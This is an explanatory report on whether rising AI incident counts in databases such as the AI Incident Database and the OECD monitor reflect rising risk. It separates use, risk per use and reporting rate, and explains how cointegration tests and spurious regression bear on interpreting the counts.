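# Do rising AI incident counts show rising risk? Cointegration, growth in use and changes in reporting

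## How AI incidents are counted, and what a count leaves out

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a fraudster cloning a woman's voice to extort money from her father. Several organisations collect these incidents in public databases. They borrow the idea from aviation and computer security, where people have long kept records of accidents and flaws so that others can avoid repeating them. But people also count the entries for each year and use the total to gauge how much harm AI does.

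The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives annual incident counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The count stayed under 100 a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a one-year rise of 55%.

That rise can be read as a sign of growing danger, and Stanford HAI places the figure under its finding that work on responsible AI is falling behind deployment. In the trade press, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a milder explanation, linking the rise to the wider presence of AI systems, which gives small errors more places to surface. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports a third explanation from Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, who attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI. These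 explanations could all be true, and the count alone cannot separate them because of how incidents come to be entered.

### Two databases and how events get into them

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident as "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." Editors therefore do not have to establish that the AI was at fault. Near misses also count, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8).

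An incident does require an event, though. McGregor and colleagues exclude a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" because no harm has happened yet, and a general warning about deepfakes in online dating because it names no specific case. They also exclude research showing that altered street signs can fool an algorithm, since nobody had exploited the weakness. The editors file such material separately, as "issues".

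Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its guidance is to submit when in doubt. An editor then checks the submission against the criteria and merges news reports of the same event into a single entry. Very few people do this work. The site names two incident editors. Its leaderboard lists 902 new incidents for Atherton, equal to almost half of the entry numbers in use by November 2026, and 93 for the next named contributor.

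The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses software to read the news for its monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into "events" and passes on the events that touch on AI. A small language model discards whatever looks irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles receive different labels, the event takes the most common one. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates. The monitor gathers articles on each event for only four days, so late coverage of an old story will probably appear as a separate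 event.

The definitions also differ. The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AIID, partly because it includes hazards. Entries for a single day that month included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a lobbying fight over Chinese data-centre parts, neither of which would meet the AIID's criteria.

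So the two totals measure different things, and we learn little from comparing their levels. Stanford HAI notes that both have risen sharply (the OECD's monthly incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026), but both also depend on news coverage. In November 2024, the OECD also began sorting incidents with language models instead of older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, comparing counts from before and after the change mixes two sorting methods.

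### What one entry stands for

The incidents vary greatly in scale. In 2026 the AIID gave a single incident number, 1824, to a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. It gave separate numbers to two crashes, two days apart, in which delivery robots hit Chicago bus shelters.

The difficulty of deciding what counts as one incident is partly unavoidable. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from the experience of editing that database. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of people in much the same way even if it rarely invents facts, and news reports often lack the detail editors need to tell the cases apart. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped to brand families as fraudsters. Nobody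 can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could defend either one entry for the whole affair or one for each family. The AIID has proposed the term "variant" for a repeat of a known incident with the same system, causes and kind of harm, but there is no general rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats count once or many times as one of the field's unsettled questions.

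A trend in the count is hard to interpret because a failure that repeats a million times in one popular product may add only one entry, fewer than a handful of unrelated odd incidents would add.

Stanford HAI's chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so its yearly totals must be based on when events happened. Editors keep adding old events, so the totals for past years keep changing. For instance, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 was not given an incident number until mid-2026. The totals of 233 and 362 are both provisional, and nobody knows which one later additions will raise more.

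The same habit complicates the latest figures. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November 2025 to January 2026 reports 108 new entries, and the next two roundups report 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, up 467 since the start of February. That is already well above the 362 for 2025, but the 467 are counted by date of entry and include many older events. A comparable total for 2026 won't be available until the year is over and the editors have worked through it.

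Atherton's choice of what to read can visibly change the worldwide count. In the spring, he searched Balkan news sources for cases he had missed. In the summer, reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least fifteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

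### Three factors behind one number

Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting or detection may have improved. A count without a denominator is equally consistent with each of these explanations.

A short formula keeps the possibilities apart:

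N = E × λ × p

N is the recorded count, the number of incidents that a database lists for a period. E is exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. λ (lambda) is the risk per use, the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting rate, p, is the share of harmful events that ends up in the database. Better detection and better reporting both raise p. The formula holds on average, so if it predicts ten entries, the actual count could easily be seven or thirteen by chance.

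Take an invented AI service over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses (λ) | 2 | 1.5 | × 0.75 |
| Harms that occur (E × λ) | 200 | 450 | × 2.25 |
| Share recorded (p) | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Entries in the database (N) | 10 | 36 | × 3.6 |

The count rises 3.6-fold even though risk per use falls by a quarter. If only use had changed, the count would still have tripled, from 10 to 30. In this report, "mechanical co-growth" means this special case, in which entries increase only because use does.

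The middle row shows that in this example AI does more than twice as much harm in the second year, even though each use has become safer. "Danger" can mean the total harm or the risk of each use. A hospital planning for casualties needs the total, E × λ. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems are becoming safer to use needs λ, and people usually mean λ when they ask whether AI is becoming riskier.

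The AIID's total, N, grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. If the reporting rate stayed the same, risk per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only a fifth. The total fits both cases equally well, because it is one number and the formula has three unknowns.

All three are hard to determine precisely. Exposure needs a unit, and Santoro uses medicine to show how much the choice of unit affects the rate. One could count every output of a model, every decision that a clinician makes with AI advice, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same set of injuries can give rates that differ by a factor of hundreds. AI as a whole has no natural unit, because miles driven by a robotaxi and questions put to a chatbot can't sensibly be added together.

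Risk per use, λ, is an average over very different activities, so it can change when the mix of activities changes. If people start asking chatbots for medical advice instead of recipes, λ may rise even though no chatbot has become worse. That would be a real change in risk, but it would need a different response than a software fault would.

The reporting rate depends on several steps. An incident enters the database only if someone notices the harm and connects it with AI, a journalist writes about it, someone submits the article or finds it in a search, and an editor accepts it. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and high-visibility cases, and Our World in Data's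 *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns of undercounting, especially where there is less media coverage. MIT's *Incident Timeline*, which sorts the AIID's reports by type of harm, adds that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

A constant bias would do little to distort a trend. If the database caught 5% of harms every year, N would still rise and fall with the harms. A change in p would distort the trend, and p probably does change, because journalists follow AI incidents more closely, editors search new languages, and new laws require some developers to report serious incidents. Interpreting a rising incident count therefore requires knowing which of the three factors changed, and by how much.

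### Wandering and steady growth

One way to approach that question is to test whether the incident count and a measure of use have a lasting link over time. Statisticians use cointegration tests for this. The tests depend on a distinction between kinds of series that is easy to miss on a chart.

A series of measurements is stationary if it keeps returning to a fixed average with a stable spread. The temperature in a room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees is an example. An open window may pull it down to 17, but the heating brings it back, and the readings scatter around 20 by about the same amount each month.

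Suppose someone tosses a coin every second and steps north for heads and south for tails. The walker's position is the sum of all the steps so far, and nothing pulls it back to the start. The typical distance from the start is about 10 steps after 100 tosses and about 100 steps after 10,000. A wandering path like this, made of accumulated random shocks, is called a stochastic trend. The individual steps are still stationary, since each is one pace north or south with equal odds. Statisticians call a series integrated of order one, or I(1), when it has a stochastic trend but its changes from one period to the next are stationary. "Integrated" means summed, and "order one" means that taking the changes once removes the wandering.

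A stochastic trend can also drift upwards, and then it looks a lot like steady growth. Two savers show the difference. Anna wants her balance to grow by €100 a month and makes up any shortfall the month after. Ben also pays in €100 a month on average, but the amount varies at random and he never corrects for it. If both miss a payment in March, Anna is back on her line in April, while Ben's balance stays €100 below where it would have been, for good. In symbols, with y for the balance in month t and u for a stationary disturbance:

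Anna: y(t) = a + b × t + u(t)

Ben: y(t) = y(t − 1) + b + u(t)

Anna's balance is stationary around a straight line, while Ben's is I(1) with a drift of b = €100 a month. Over a dozen months, their bank statements could look almost the same. This matters because the AIID series that Stanford HAI charts has only 14 yearly values.

AI use is probably more like Ben's account. A successful product launch brings in users, many of them stay, and the next year's growth starts from the higher level. The formula shows how such a shock would travel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

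log N = log E + log λ + log p

If log E has a stochastic trend, so does log N, unless movements in the other two terms cancel it out. The same is true of log λ and log p, so we can't tell from a stochastic trend in the incident count alone which of the three terms it came from.

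## What a cointegration test can say about incidents and use

Comparing the incident count with a measure of use helps to show where the count's stochastic trend comes from. If the trend comes from use, the two series should move together over the long run.

The walker who tosses a coin before every step now has a companion, who stops at shop windows and then hurries to catch up. After an hour the two could be almost anywhere, and each path has a stochastic trend. But the gap between them never gets very large and keeps returning to its usual few paces, so it is stationary even though neither position is. If the companion tossed her own coin before every step instead, the gap would have a stochastic trend too.

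Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, gave this idea a formal definition and a test. Two I(1) series y and x are cointegrated if y − b × x is stationary for some number b. Most combinations of two wandering series also wander, and for many pairs no such b exists. When one does, multiplying x by b makes its long swings match those in y, so the subtraction cancels them.

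Stock and Watson (1988), in *Testing for Common Trends*, describe cointegrated series as stationary parts plus a smaller number of shared random walks, or stochastic trends. If incidents have a stochastic trend only because use does, the two series share one trend, and one weighted combination of them is stationary. If risk per use has a stochastic trend of its own, the two series contain two trends, and no weighted combination can remove both.

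### The Engle–Granger test, step by step

Engle and Granger's test works on one pair of series at a time. Here the pair is the logarithm of the monthly incident count, log N, and the logarithm of monthly use, log E.

The analyst first uses a unit-root test to check that both series are I(1). A series has a unit root, also called a stochastic trend, when last month's value carries over into this month's with a coefficient of exactly one. Engle and Granger tested American consumption from 1947 to 1981 and found no sign that its level returned to an average, though its quarterly changes clearly did.

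The next step is to fit a straight line by least squares:

log N(t) = a + b × log E(t) + z(t)

Because both series are in logarithms, b is the percentage by which incidents rise when use rises by 1%. The residual z(t) is the distance between month t and the line. If the series are cointegrated, least squares estimates b very accurately in a long sample, because any other slope would leave some of the series' wandering in the residual and make the residual very large.

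The third step is to test whether the residual wanders. The analyst runs a second regression, which explains each change in z by the level of z one month earlier:

z(t) − z(t − 1) = −θ × z(t − 1) + recent changes in z + error

If θ is zero, z is a random walk, and after a month far above the line it is no more likely to fall than to rise. If θ is 0.3, about 30% of any gap closes in a month. The terms for recent changes account for short-run patterns that would otherwise distort the estimate of θ. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test uses this regression, and its statistic is the estimate of θ divided by the estimate's standard error.

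Finally, the analyst compares the statistic with a threshold and rejects the starting assumption of no cointegration only if the statistic is larger. With 100 observations, Engle and Granger put the threshold at 3.17 for a test that should find cointegration 5% of the time when there is none.

That threshold is higher than the one for an ordinary series because the analyst never observes the true gap. Least squares chooses the slope that makes the residual as small as possible, so the residual looks steadier than the true gap. A worked example for the Stata statistics package, *Cointegration or spurious regression?*, shows the difference. For a regression without a constant, the ordinary threshold is 1.95, but with an estimated slope it is 2.76. Two unrelated simulated series gave a statistic of 1.60, and two cointegrated ones gave 5.96. The ordinary threshold applies if the analyst knows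 the slope beforehand, and for incidents the formula N = E × λ × p supplies one.

Engle and Granger's examples show that two series can rise together without being cointegrated. American wages and prices both rose from the 1950s through the 1970s, but their test statistics fell far short of the threshold. Consumption and income passed, with a statistic of 4.3 in a simpler version of the test and 3.1, right at the threshold, in the version with four lagged changes.

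The test also misses many real links. Engle and Granger simulated cointegrated series of 100 observations in which a tenth of the gap closed each period. The ADF test detected the link in only 11% of the samples, and in 31% when a fifth of the gap closed each period. The rates were 61% and 90% in a second set-up, where the changes had a strong four-period pattern. So when the test finds no cointegration between incidents and use, the reason may be that the series are short.

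Their last example is close to the problem of AI incidents. Economists write MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, P the price level, Y real output and V the velocity of money, how often money changes hands. Nobody observes V directly, so it is whatever makes the equation balance, just as λ × p is whatever connects use with recorded incidents. If velocity is stationary, the logarithms of money and of national income should be cointegrated with a slope of one. Engle and Granger tried four measures of money. Only M2, a fairly broad measure, came close, with test statistics of 3.23 and 3.13 depending on which variable was on the left of the regression. The other three failed. Whether velocity looked stable therefore depended on how they measured money. Measures of AI use such as subscribers, conversations and spending differ from each other at least as much.

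### Error correction and the Johansen test

If two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must adjust to close the gap between them. Engle and Granger proved that every cointegrated pair has an error-correction model, in which this period's changes depend partly on last period's gap, and that any I(1) series generated by such a model are cointegrated. In their data, consumption closed about 14% of its gap with income each quarter, while income showed no clear response.

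For incidents, the model follows from the formula. Write r(t) for log N(t) − log E(t), the logarithm of recorded incidents per unit of use, and suppose that 30% of any departure from its average c disappears each month. Then

change in log N = change in log E − 0.3 × (r(t − 1) − c) + new shock

If a television documentary sets off a wave of reports and raises r by 0.20, the count is about 22% higher than expected from use. The excess in r might then fall to 0.14 the next month and 0.10 the month after. It shrinks because waves of press attention end on their own. Error correction here doesn't require a force that restores a balance, though economists often picture it that way, as when households cut back after overspending. Use could also respond, for instance if bad press drove customers away, and the full model has a second equation for that.

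An error-correction model also doesn't establish what causes what. Campbell and Perron (1991), in a guide to these methods for economists, point out that the same pattern appears when one series merely forecasts another. For example, long-term interest rates reflect investors' expectations of short-term rates, so the difference between long-term and short-term rates helps to predict short-term rates without causing them to change.

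The Danish statistician Søren Johansen built a test on the error-correction model itself. Johansen (1987), in *Statistical Analysis of Cointegration Vectors*, treats all the series alike, so the analyst need not choose one for the left side of a regression. In its simplest form the model is

change in x(t) = Π × x(t − 1) + error

where x(t) holds log N and log E, and Π is a table of four coefficients that link last month's levels to this month's changes. The rank of Π, the number of its independent rows, equals the number of independent stationary combinations. With two series, a rank of zero means that there is no cointegration, and a rank of one means that there is a single stationary combination. A rank of two means that both series were stationary all along.

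To estimate the rank, Johansen first removes the influence of recent changes from both the changes and the levels. The procedure then finds the combination of levels that correlates most strongly with some combination of changes, followed by the next strongest. The reasoning is that the level of a random walk says almost nothing about its next step, whereas a stationary gap does predict a change, because a large gap tends to shrink. If q1 and q2 are the two squared correlations and T is the number of observations, the statistic for "no cointegration" is

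−T × (log(1 − q1) + log(1 − q2))

A large value counts against that hypothesis. As with the Engle–Granger test, the thresholds come from special tables.

Once the analyst has settled on a rank of one, they can also use Johansen's framework to test the weights. One hypothesis Johansen suggests is that two variables enter the relation only through their difference, which for incidents and use means that the slope is one. The test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so the analyst can check the slope that the formula gives.

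Gonzalo and Lee (1998), in *Pitfalls in testing for long run relationships*, explain that the two tests differ because they optimise different things. Engle and Granger's regression finds the combination of the series with the least variance, while Johansen's method finds the one most correlated with changes in the series. Data that break the assumptions can therefore produce a misleading result in one test but not the other. Gonzalo and Lee recommend running both tests and examining the series more closely when the results disagree.

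### Reading the result through the formula

In the logarithmic form of the formula, log E has a coefficient of one. Moving it to the left leaves

log N − log E = log λ + log p

The left side is the log rate, r, which an analyst can compute from the count and the measure of use. The right side gives its components. Chance scatter in the counts adds noise but no lasting drift. With the slope fixed at one, testing for cointegration means testing whether log λ + log p is stationary.

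Suppose the product of risk per use and the reporting rate is stationary, and use has a stochastic trend. Then incidents and use are cointegrated. Risk per use may jump for two months after a faulty software release, and reporting may surge during a scandal, but their product returns to the same level. If risk is constant and incidents rise only because use does (mechanical co-growth), we should also see cointegration, with a slope of one.

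A long-run link between AI incidents and use, as found by a cointegration test, is not evidence that each use has become riskier. If risk per use were climbing steadily and reporting stayed the same, incidents would grow faster than use, and a long-run link with a slope of one would no longer hold. Total harm can still grow along with use, even if risk per use does not rise.

This is a misread link, meaning that the test has found a real link but the analyst draws the wrong conclusion from it. A false test result is a separate problem, in which the test indicates cointegration between series that aren't cointegrated. Gonzalo and Lee call this spurious cointegration, and their simulations show that in some situations it becomes more likely as the sample grows. Better tests can reduce false results, but they can't prevent a misreading, because even a perfect test would find the same link.

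If the log rate is not stationary, then log λ, log p or both have drifted. Because the test uses only N and E, distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence about reporting, such as a comparison of the database with hospital or police records.

A rate can also be stationary while the factors behind it drift, if those drifts cancel out. In each of the invented cases below, the amount of use triples and the database ends up with 48 entries.

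| | At the start | Only use changes | Risk doubles, reporting halves | Risk halves, reporting doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (E) | 100 million | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million uses (λ) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Harms that occur (E × λ) | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Share recorded (p) | 8% | 8% | 4% | 16% |
| Entries (N) | 16 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The number of harms differs by a factor of four between the last two columns, but neither the count nor a cointegration test shows the difference. The test would mislead over a long period only if the two drifts kept offsetting each other, which unrelated trends would not do. A common cause could make them offset. For example, newspapers may lose interest in a type of harm as it becomes common, so that p falls as λ rises, or a new safety law might make developers both fix faults and report more of them. Even then, p and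 λ would have to change by the same proportion. Exact cancellation over decades seems unlikely to me as a general explanation.

Over three years of noisy data, though, a rough offset would be enough to pass the test.

### How a free slope can hide rising risk

So far the slope has been fixed at one. The standard Engle–Granger regression estimates it instead, and the estimate can absorb a rise in risk. Suppose that reporting is constant, that log use grows by 0.05 a month plus a small stochastic trend S, and that log risk grows by 0.02 a month. Leaving out constants, and writing u for stationary noise,

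log E(t) = 0.05 × t + S(t)

log λ(t) = 0.02 × t

log N(t) = 0.07 × t + S(t) + u(t)

With S and u set to zero, the series grow like this:

| Months | Use (E) | Risk per use (λ) | Count (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

Each use is about twice as dangerous after three years. But when an analyst regresses log N on log E, the steady growth in both series dominates everything else. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, shows that the fitted slope then tends towards the ratio of the two growth rates, here 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4. The residual is

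log N − 1.4 × log E = (0.07 − 0.07) × t + (1 − 1.4) × S + u = −0.4 × S + u

The slope has absorbed the growth in risk, so the residual no longer shows it. The residual contains only noise and −0.4 × S, a scaled-down copy of the stochastic trend. Strictly speaking, the series are not cointegrated with a slope of 1.4, because −0.4 × S does not return to a fixed mean.

This may not show up in a short sample. Suppose the monthly shocks to S are typically about 0.02 and the noise is typically about 0.15, roughly the chance scatter of a count of 45 a month, which is close to the AI Incident Database's recent pace. After 36 months, S will typically have moved about 0.12 from its start. Multiplied by 0.4, that is about 0.05, a third of the noise in a single month. The residual would look stationary on a chart, and the test would probably find it stationary too. When Campbell and Perron simulated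 single series with nearly this mix of stochastic trend and noise, an ADF test on 100 observations wrongly rejected the stochastic trend in 96% of them.

The analyst would then report a false test result, that incidents and use are cointegrated with a slope of 1.4. A reader who takes "cointegrated" to mean "incidents merely follow use" will also miss the doubling of risk.

The remedy is to fix the slope at one and test the log rate directly:

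log N − log E = 0.02 × t + u

S now cancels because it enters both series with the same weight, and the growth in risk remains. The analyst should test this rate, recorded incidents per use, for both a unit root and a trend by adding a constant and a time trend to the ADF regression. If the test rejects the unit root and finds no trend, the rate has been steady. If it rejects the unit root but finds a trend, the rate has been rising or falling along a line. If it can't reject the unit root, the rate may be wandering, or the sample may be too short to tell.

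In the example, the trend is easy to detect. With 36 months of data and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimated trend has a standard error of about 0.0024, and the true trend of 0.02 is roughly eight times that. The analyst would know that growth in use could not explain the whole rise, but would not know whether risk or reporting had caused the trend.

Leaving out the trend term would make the result harder to interpret. A rate that rises along a straight line is not stationary around a fixed average, so the test will often fail to reject a unit root, and it does not show that the rate is rising steadily.

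Published definitions differ on whether a straight-line trend may remain in the combination. Stock and Watson require the combination to cancel the steady growth in the series as well as the stochastic trends, so by their definition incidents and use in the example are not cointegrated with a slope of one. Campbell and Perron also accept a weaker kind, "stochastic cointegration", in which a straight-line trend may remain. The example meets that weaker definition, even as risk doubles. In Johansen's method, the analyst decides whether the model allows a trend in the long-run relation (Johansen, *Cointegration. Overview and Development*). If it does not, the weights alone have to remove the steady growth. Readers of a cointegration result therefore need to know the slope and whether the analyst allowed for a trend.

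### Other reasons for a slope above or below one

A fitted slope of 1.4 can come from two separate growth rates, but it may also arise because recorded incidents per use depend on the amount of use. If λ × p is proportional to E raised to the power 0.4, the true slope is 1.4, and recorded incidents per use rise by about 32% each time use doubles. The series can then be genuinely cointegrated while recorded incidents per use keep rising.

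Changes in risk per use or in reporting could each move the slope away from one. Risk per use might rise as use grows if later customers were less careful than early ones, or if AI agents caused trouble mainly by interacting with one another. It might fall if developers learned from each failure. Journalists may pay more attention to a product once millions of people use it, which pushes the slope above one. Limits on how many cases a small team of editors can process push it below one, as does a rule that gives a single entry to a failure repeated thousands of times.

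The measure of use can also distort the slope. Suppose an analyst counts subscribers, and each subscriber holds more conversations every year. Exposure then grows faster than the measure, and the slope can exceed one even if risk is constant. Spending may instead grow faster than exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis by AIUC, which has an interest in AI insurance, divides the number of AI Incident Database entries by business spending on AI model APIs. Incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell to 8.7% of its initial level.

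That ratio is the slope-one rate, though AIUC did not test it for cointegration. In logarithms, a line through the start and end points would have a slope of about 0.2. A regression with a free slope might fit those data well while hiding a fall of more than 90% in the rate. AIUC also combined several measures of incidents and use into an index and rebuilt it 45 times, leaving out one or two components each time. The ratio trended downwards in 44 versions. It is therefore less likely that one odd series produced the fall, but the measures still may not capture exposure. Business spending is a poor measure of how much people use AI for deepfakes and romance scams, which make up part of the database. The ratio could also have fallen because people reported a smaller share of incidents.

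Estimation error is a more ordinary explanation. Stata's cointegrated example had a true slope of 0.70, and 100 observations gave an estimate of 0.73. With 14 yearly values, the error could be much larger. The slope may even be meaningless, because two unrelated series can produce one if both drift upwards. Whelan simulated pairs of such series, with one drifting twice as fast as the other, and the fitted slopes averaged 2.0 and appeared highly statistically significant.

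When a slope differs from one, the next step is to compare measures of use, look for changes in reporting and examine the log rate over time. Count models with log use as an offset also fix its coefficient at one.

### What researchers have tested so far

Literature searches, repeated in December 2026, found no published study that applies a cointegration test, such as Engle–Granger or Johansen, to AI incident counts and use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does warn that incident counts mix true harm rates with the scale of deployment, delays in reporting and media attention.

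The closest work on AI, *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026), applies the Engle–Granger method, country by country, to patents for AI, AI-enhanced robots and traditional robots. According to a footnote, the series for every country except the United States contain a few zeros, which could bias the estimates. Incident data have the same problem, because zero has no logarithm and months without incidents are common for a single product or a rare kind of harm.

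Outside AI, *Modelling recorded crime* (2008) comes closer, because recorded crime also depends on what people report. It looks for cointegrated models of violent crime using annual data from 1978 to 2006. It uses ADF tests alongside KPSS tests, which make the opposite starting assumption that a series is stationary. Using both helps to distinguish evidence of a stochastic trend from a lack of evidence. Even so, the results for one variable suggested more strongly that it needed differencing twice, but the analysis treated it as I(1), meaning it needed differencing only once, based on the overall picture.

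That study had 29 yearly values, while the AI Incident Database series that Stanford HAI charts has 14. Engle and Granger calculated their thresholds for 100 observations. Monthly counts would give more observations, but a few years of them would still cover only a few years of slow change, and an analyst would also need a monthly measure of use.

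## When cointegration tests find a link that is not there

Economists developed cointegration tests partly because ordinary regression often finds links between unrelated series. In 1926, the British statistician Udny Yule called such links "nonsense correlations". He gave the example of the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate, which moved closely together from 1866 to 1911, though neither could plausibly have affected the other.

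*Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) describes how Yule studied such correlations by shuffling packs of playing cards and using the draws as random numbers. The draws had correlations near zero. When he added them up to make independent random walks, many pairs had correlations close to one. When he summed them a second time, a correlation close to one became the most likely result. Random walks easily line up by chance because each makes a few long swings instead of many separate movements.

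Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often regressions find a link between unrelated random walks. They simulated independent walks of 50 observations 100 times and regressed one walk on another. The usual test at the 5% level found a link in 76% of the runs. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the figure was 96%. Analysts normally call a slope significant if its t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error, exceeds about 2, but Granger and Newbold estimated that the threshold for these series should have been about 11.2. When they regressed the changes in one walk on the changes in another, the test found a false link in only 8% of runs.

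The econometrician Peter Phillips explained these results in 1986. If two unrelated series are stationary, the estimated slope shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If they are random walks, the slope doesn't shrink towards zero, but its standard error still does, as if each month were new evidence. The t-statistic therefore grows with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data typically doubles it, and with enough data the regression is almost certain to find a link.

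The problem is worse when the series also drift upwards, as AI incidents and AI use both do. In Whelan's simulations of unrelated drifting series with 500 observations, the t-statistic averaged 233. *Distance correlation* can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones, but *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations in which distance correlation was also substantial for independent walks.

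The residual of a spurious regression also wanders. Granger and Newbold advised economists to treat a strongly persistent residual as evidence that the equation is wrong. The Engle–Granger test turns that advice into a formal test of the residual, and it works as intended for ordinary random walks.

Their other advice, to work with changes, does not apply to cointegration tests. *Why Bahar and Hausmann Tell Us Nothing About Venezuelan Migration Flows* (2025) criticises a study for running the Engle–Granger test on first differences. The changes in an I(1) series are stationary, so the residual is stationary whether or not the levels are linked. The paper proves that the probability of falsely finding cointegration in this way approaches one as the sample grows.

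### Explosive growth

Even a correctly run test assumes that both series are I(1), and a fast-growing series may not be. Gonzalo and Lee studied unrelated series that differ from I(1) in ways that standard unit-root tests often miss. They call it a pitfall when the rate of false findings approaches 100% as the sample grows.

In one experiment, x is a random walk and y follows

y(t) = a × y(t − 1) + shock

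The shocks to the two series are independent, so the series are not linked. If the growth root, a, exceeds one, y is explosive, meaning it tends to move away from its starting level at an increasing speed. For each value of a, Gonzalo and Lee simulated 1,000 pairs of series with 100 observations and tested them at the 5% level. The table gives the share of runs in which each test found cointegration.

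| Growth root of y | Engle–Granger, y on the left | Engle–Granger, x on the left | Johansen trace test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 1.01 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 1.02 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.03 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 73.6% |
| 1.05 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 96.5% |

In monthly data, even a root as close to one as 1.05 means growth of about 80% a year. The AI Incident Database's count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is equivalent to about 3.7% a month and falls between the last two rows of the table.

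The tests give such different results because Johansen's procedure tests whether some combination of levels predicts the next changes. The level of an explosive series does so on its own, without x, since at a root of 1.05 the next change is on average 5% of the current level. The procedure counts this as a long-run relation, even though y is moving away from its average instead of returning to it. The Engle–Granger test reports cointegration only when gaps tend to shrink, and here they grow.

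Gonzalo and Lee thought an economic series could plausibly be explosive for a while, but not forever. Their example, from the mid-1990s, was the number of internet connections over the previous three years. The early growth of AI chatbots is an obvious modern counterpart.

### What logarithms solve and what they leave

Taking logarithms deals with steady exponential growth. If use starts at E(0) and grows by 5% a month, then

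E(t) = E(0) × 1.05^t

log E(t) = log E(0) + 0.049 × t

Taking logs turns multiplying by the same factor every month into adding the same amount, so the curve becomes a straight line. If the growth rate also varies at random around its average, log use is a random walk with drift, which is I(1), as the tests require.

The analyst still has to model the straight-line trend correctly. Gonzalo and Lee simulated unrelated random walks with drift and tested them with several versions of Johansen's model. The trace test reported a false link in 2% of runs when the model allowed the monthly changes to have a non-zero average, and in 100% when the model's constant was only inside the long-run relation. Drift makes the changes partly predictable, and the second version can account for that only through a long-run relation.

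But growth in AI use has probably not been steady. If it speeds up, log use curves upwards. If the growth rate has a stochastic trend, log use is I(2), meaning that only the changes in its changes are stationary. In other series, shocks fade so slowly that they are hard to distinguish from permanent ones with a unit-root test. Gonzalo and Lee simulated unrelated pairs of each kind, again with 100 observations. In the table, "lagged changes" are recent changes that both tests can include as terms.

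| Unrelated pair of series | Engle–Granger | Johansen trace test |
|---|---|---|
| Trend speeds up, model allows only steady drift | 6.7% | 62.2% |
| Growth rate wanders, no lagged changes | 4.2% | 98.0% |
| Growth rate wanders, one lagged change | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Shocks fade very slowly, no lagged changes | 63.6% | 83.2% |
| Shocks fade very slowly, three lagged changes | 14.6% | 22.4% |

For the accelerating trend, the trace test's rate of false findings fell to 1.8% when the model also let the changes follow a trend. Adding lagged changes helped in the other cases, but 14 yearly incident totals are too few to include many of them. The Engle–Granger test performed well when growth was unusual but poorly when shocks faded slowly, so an analyst can't rely on it alone.

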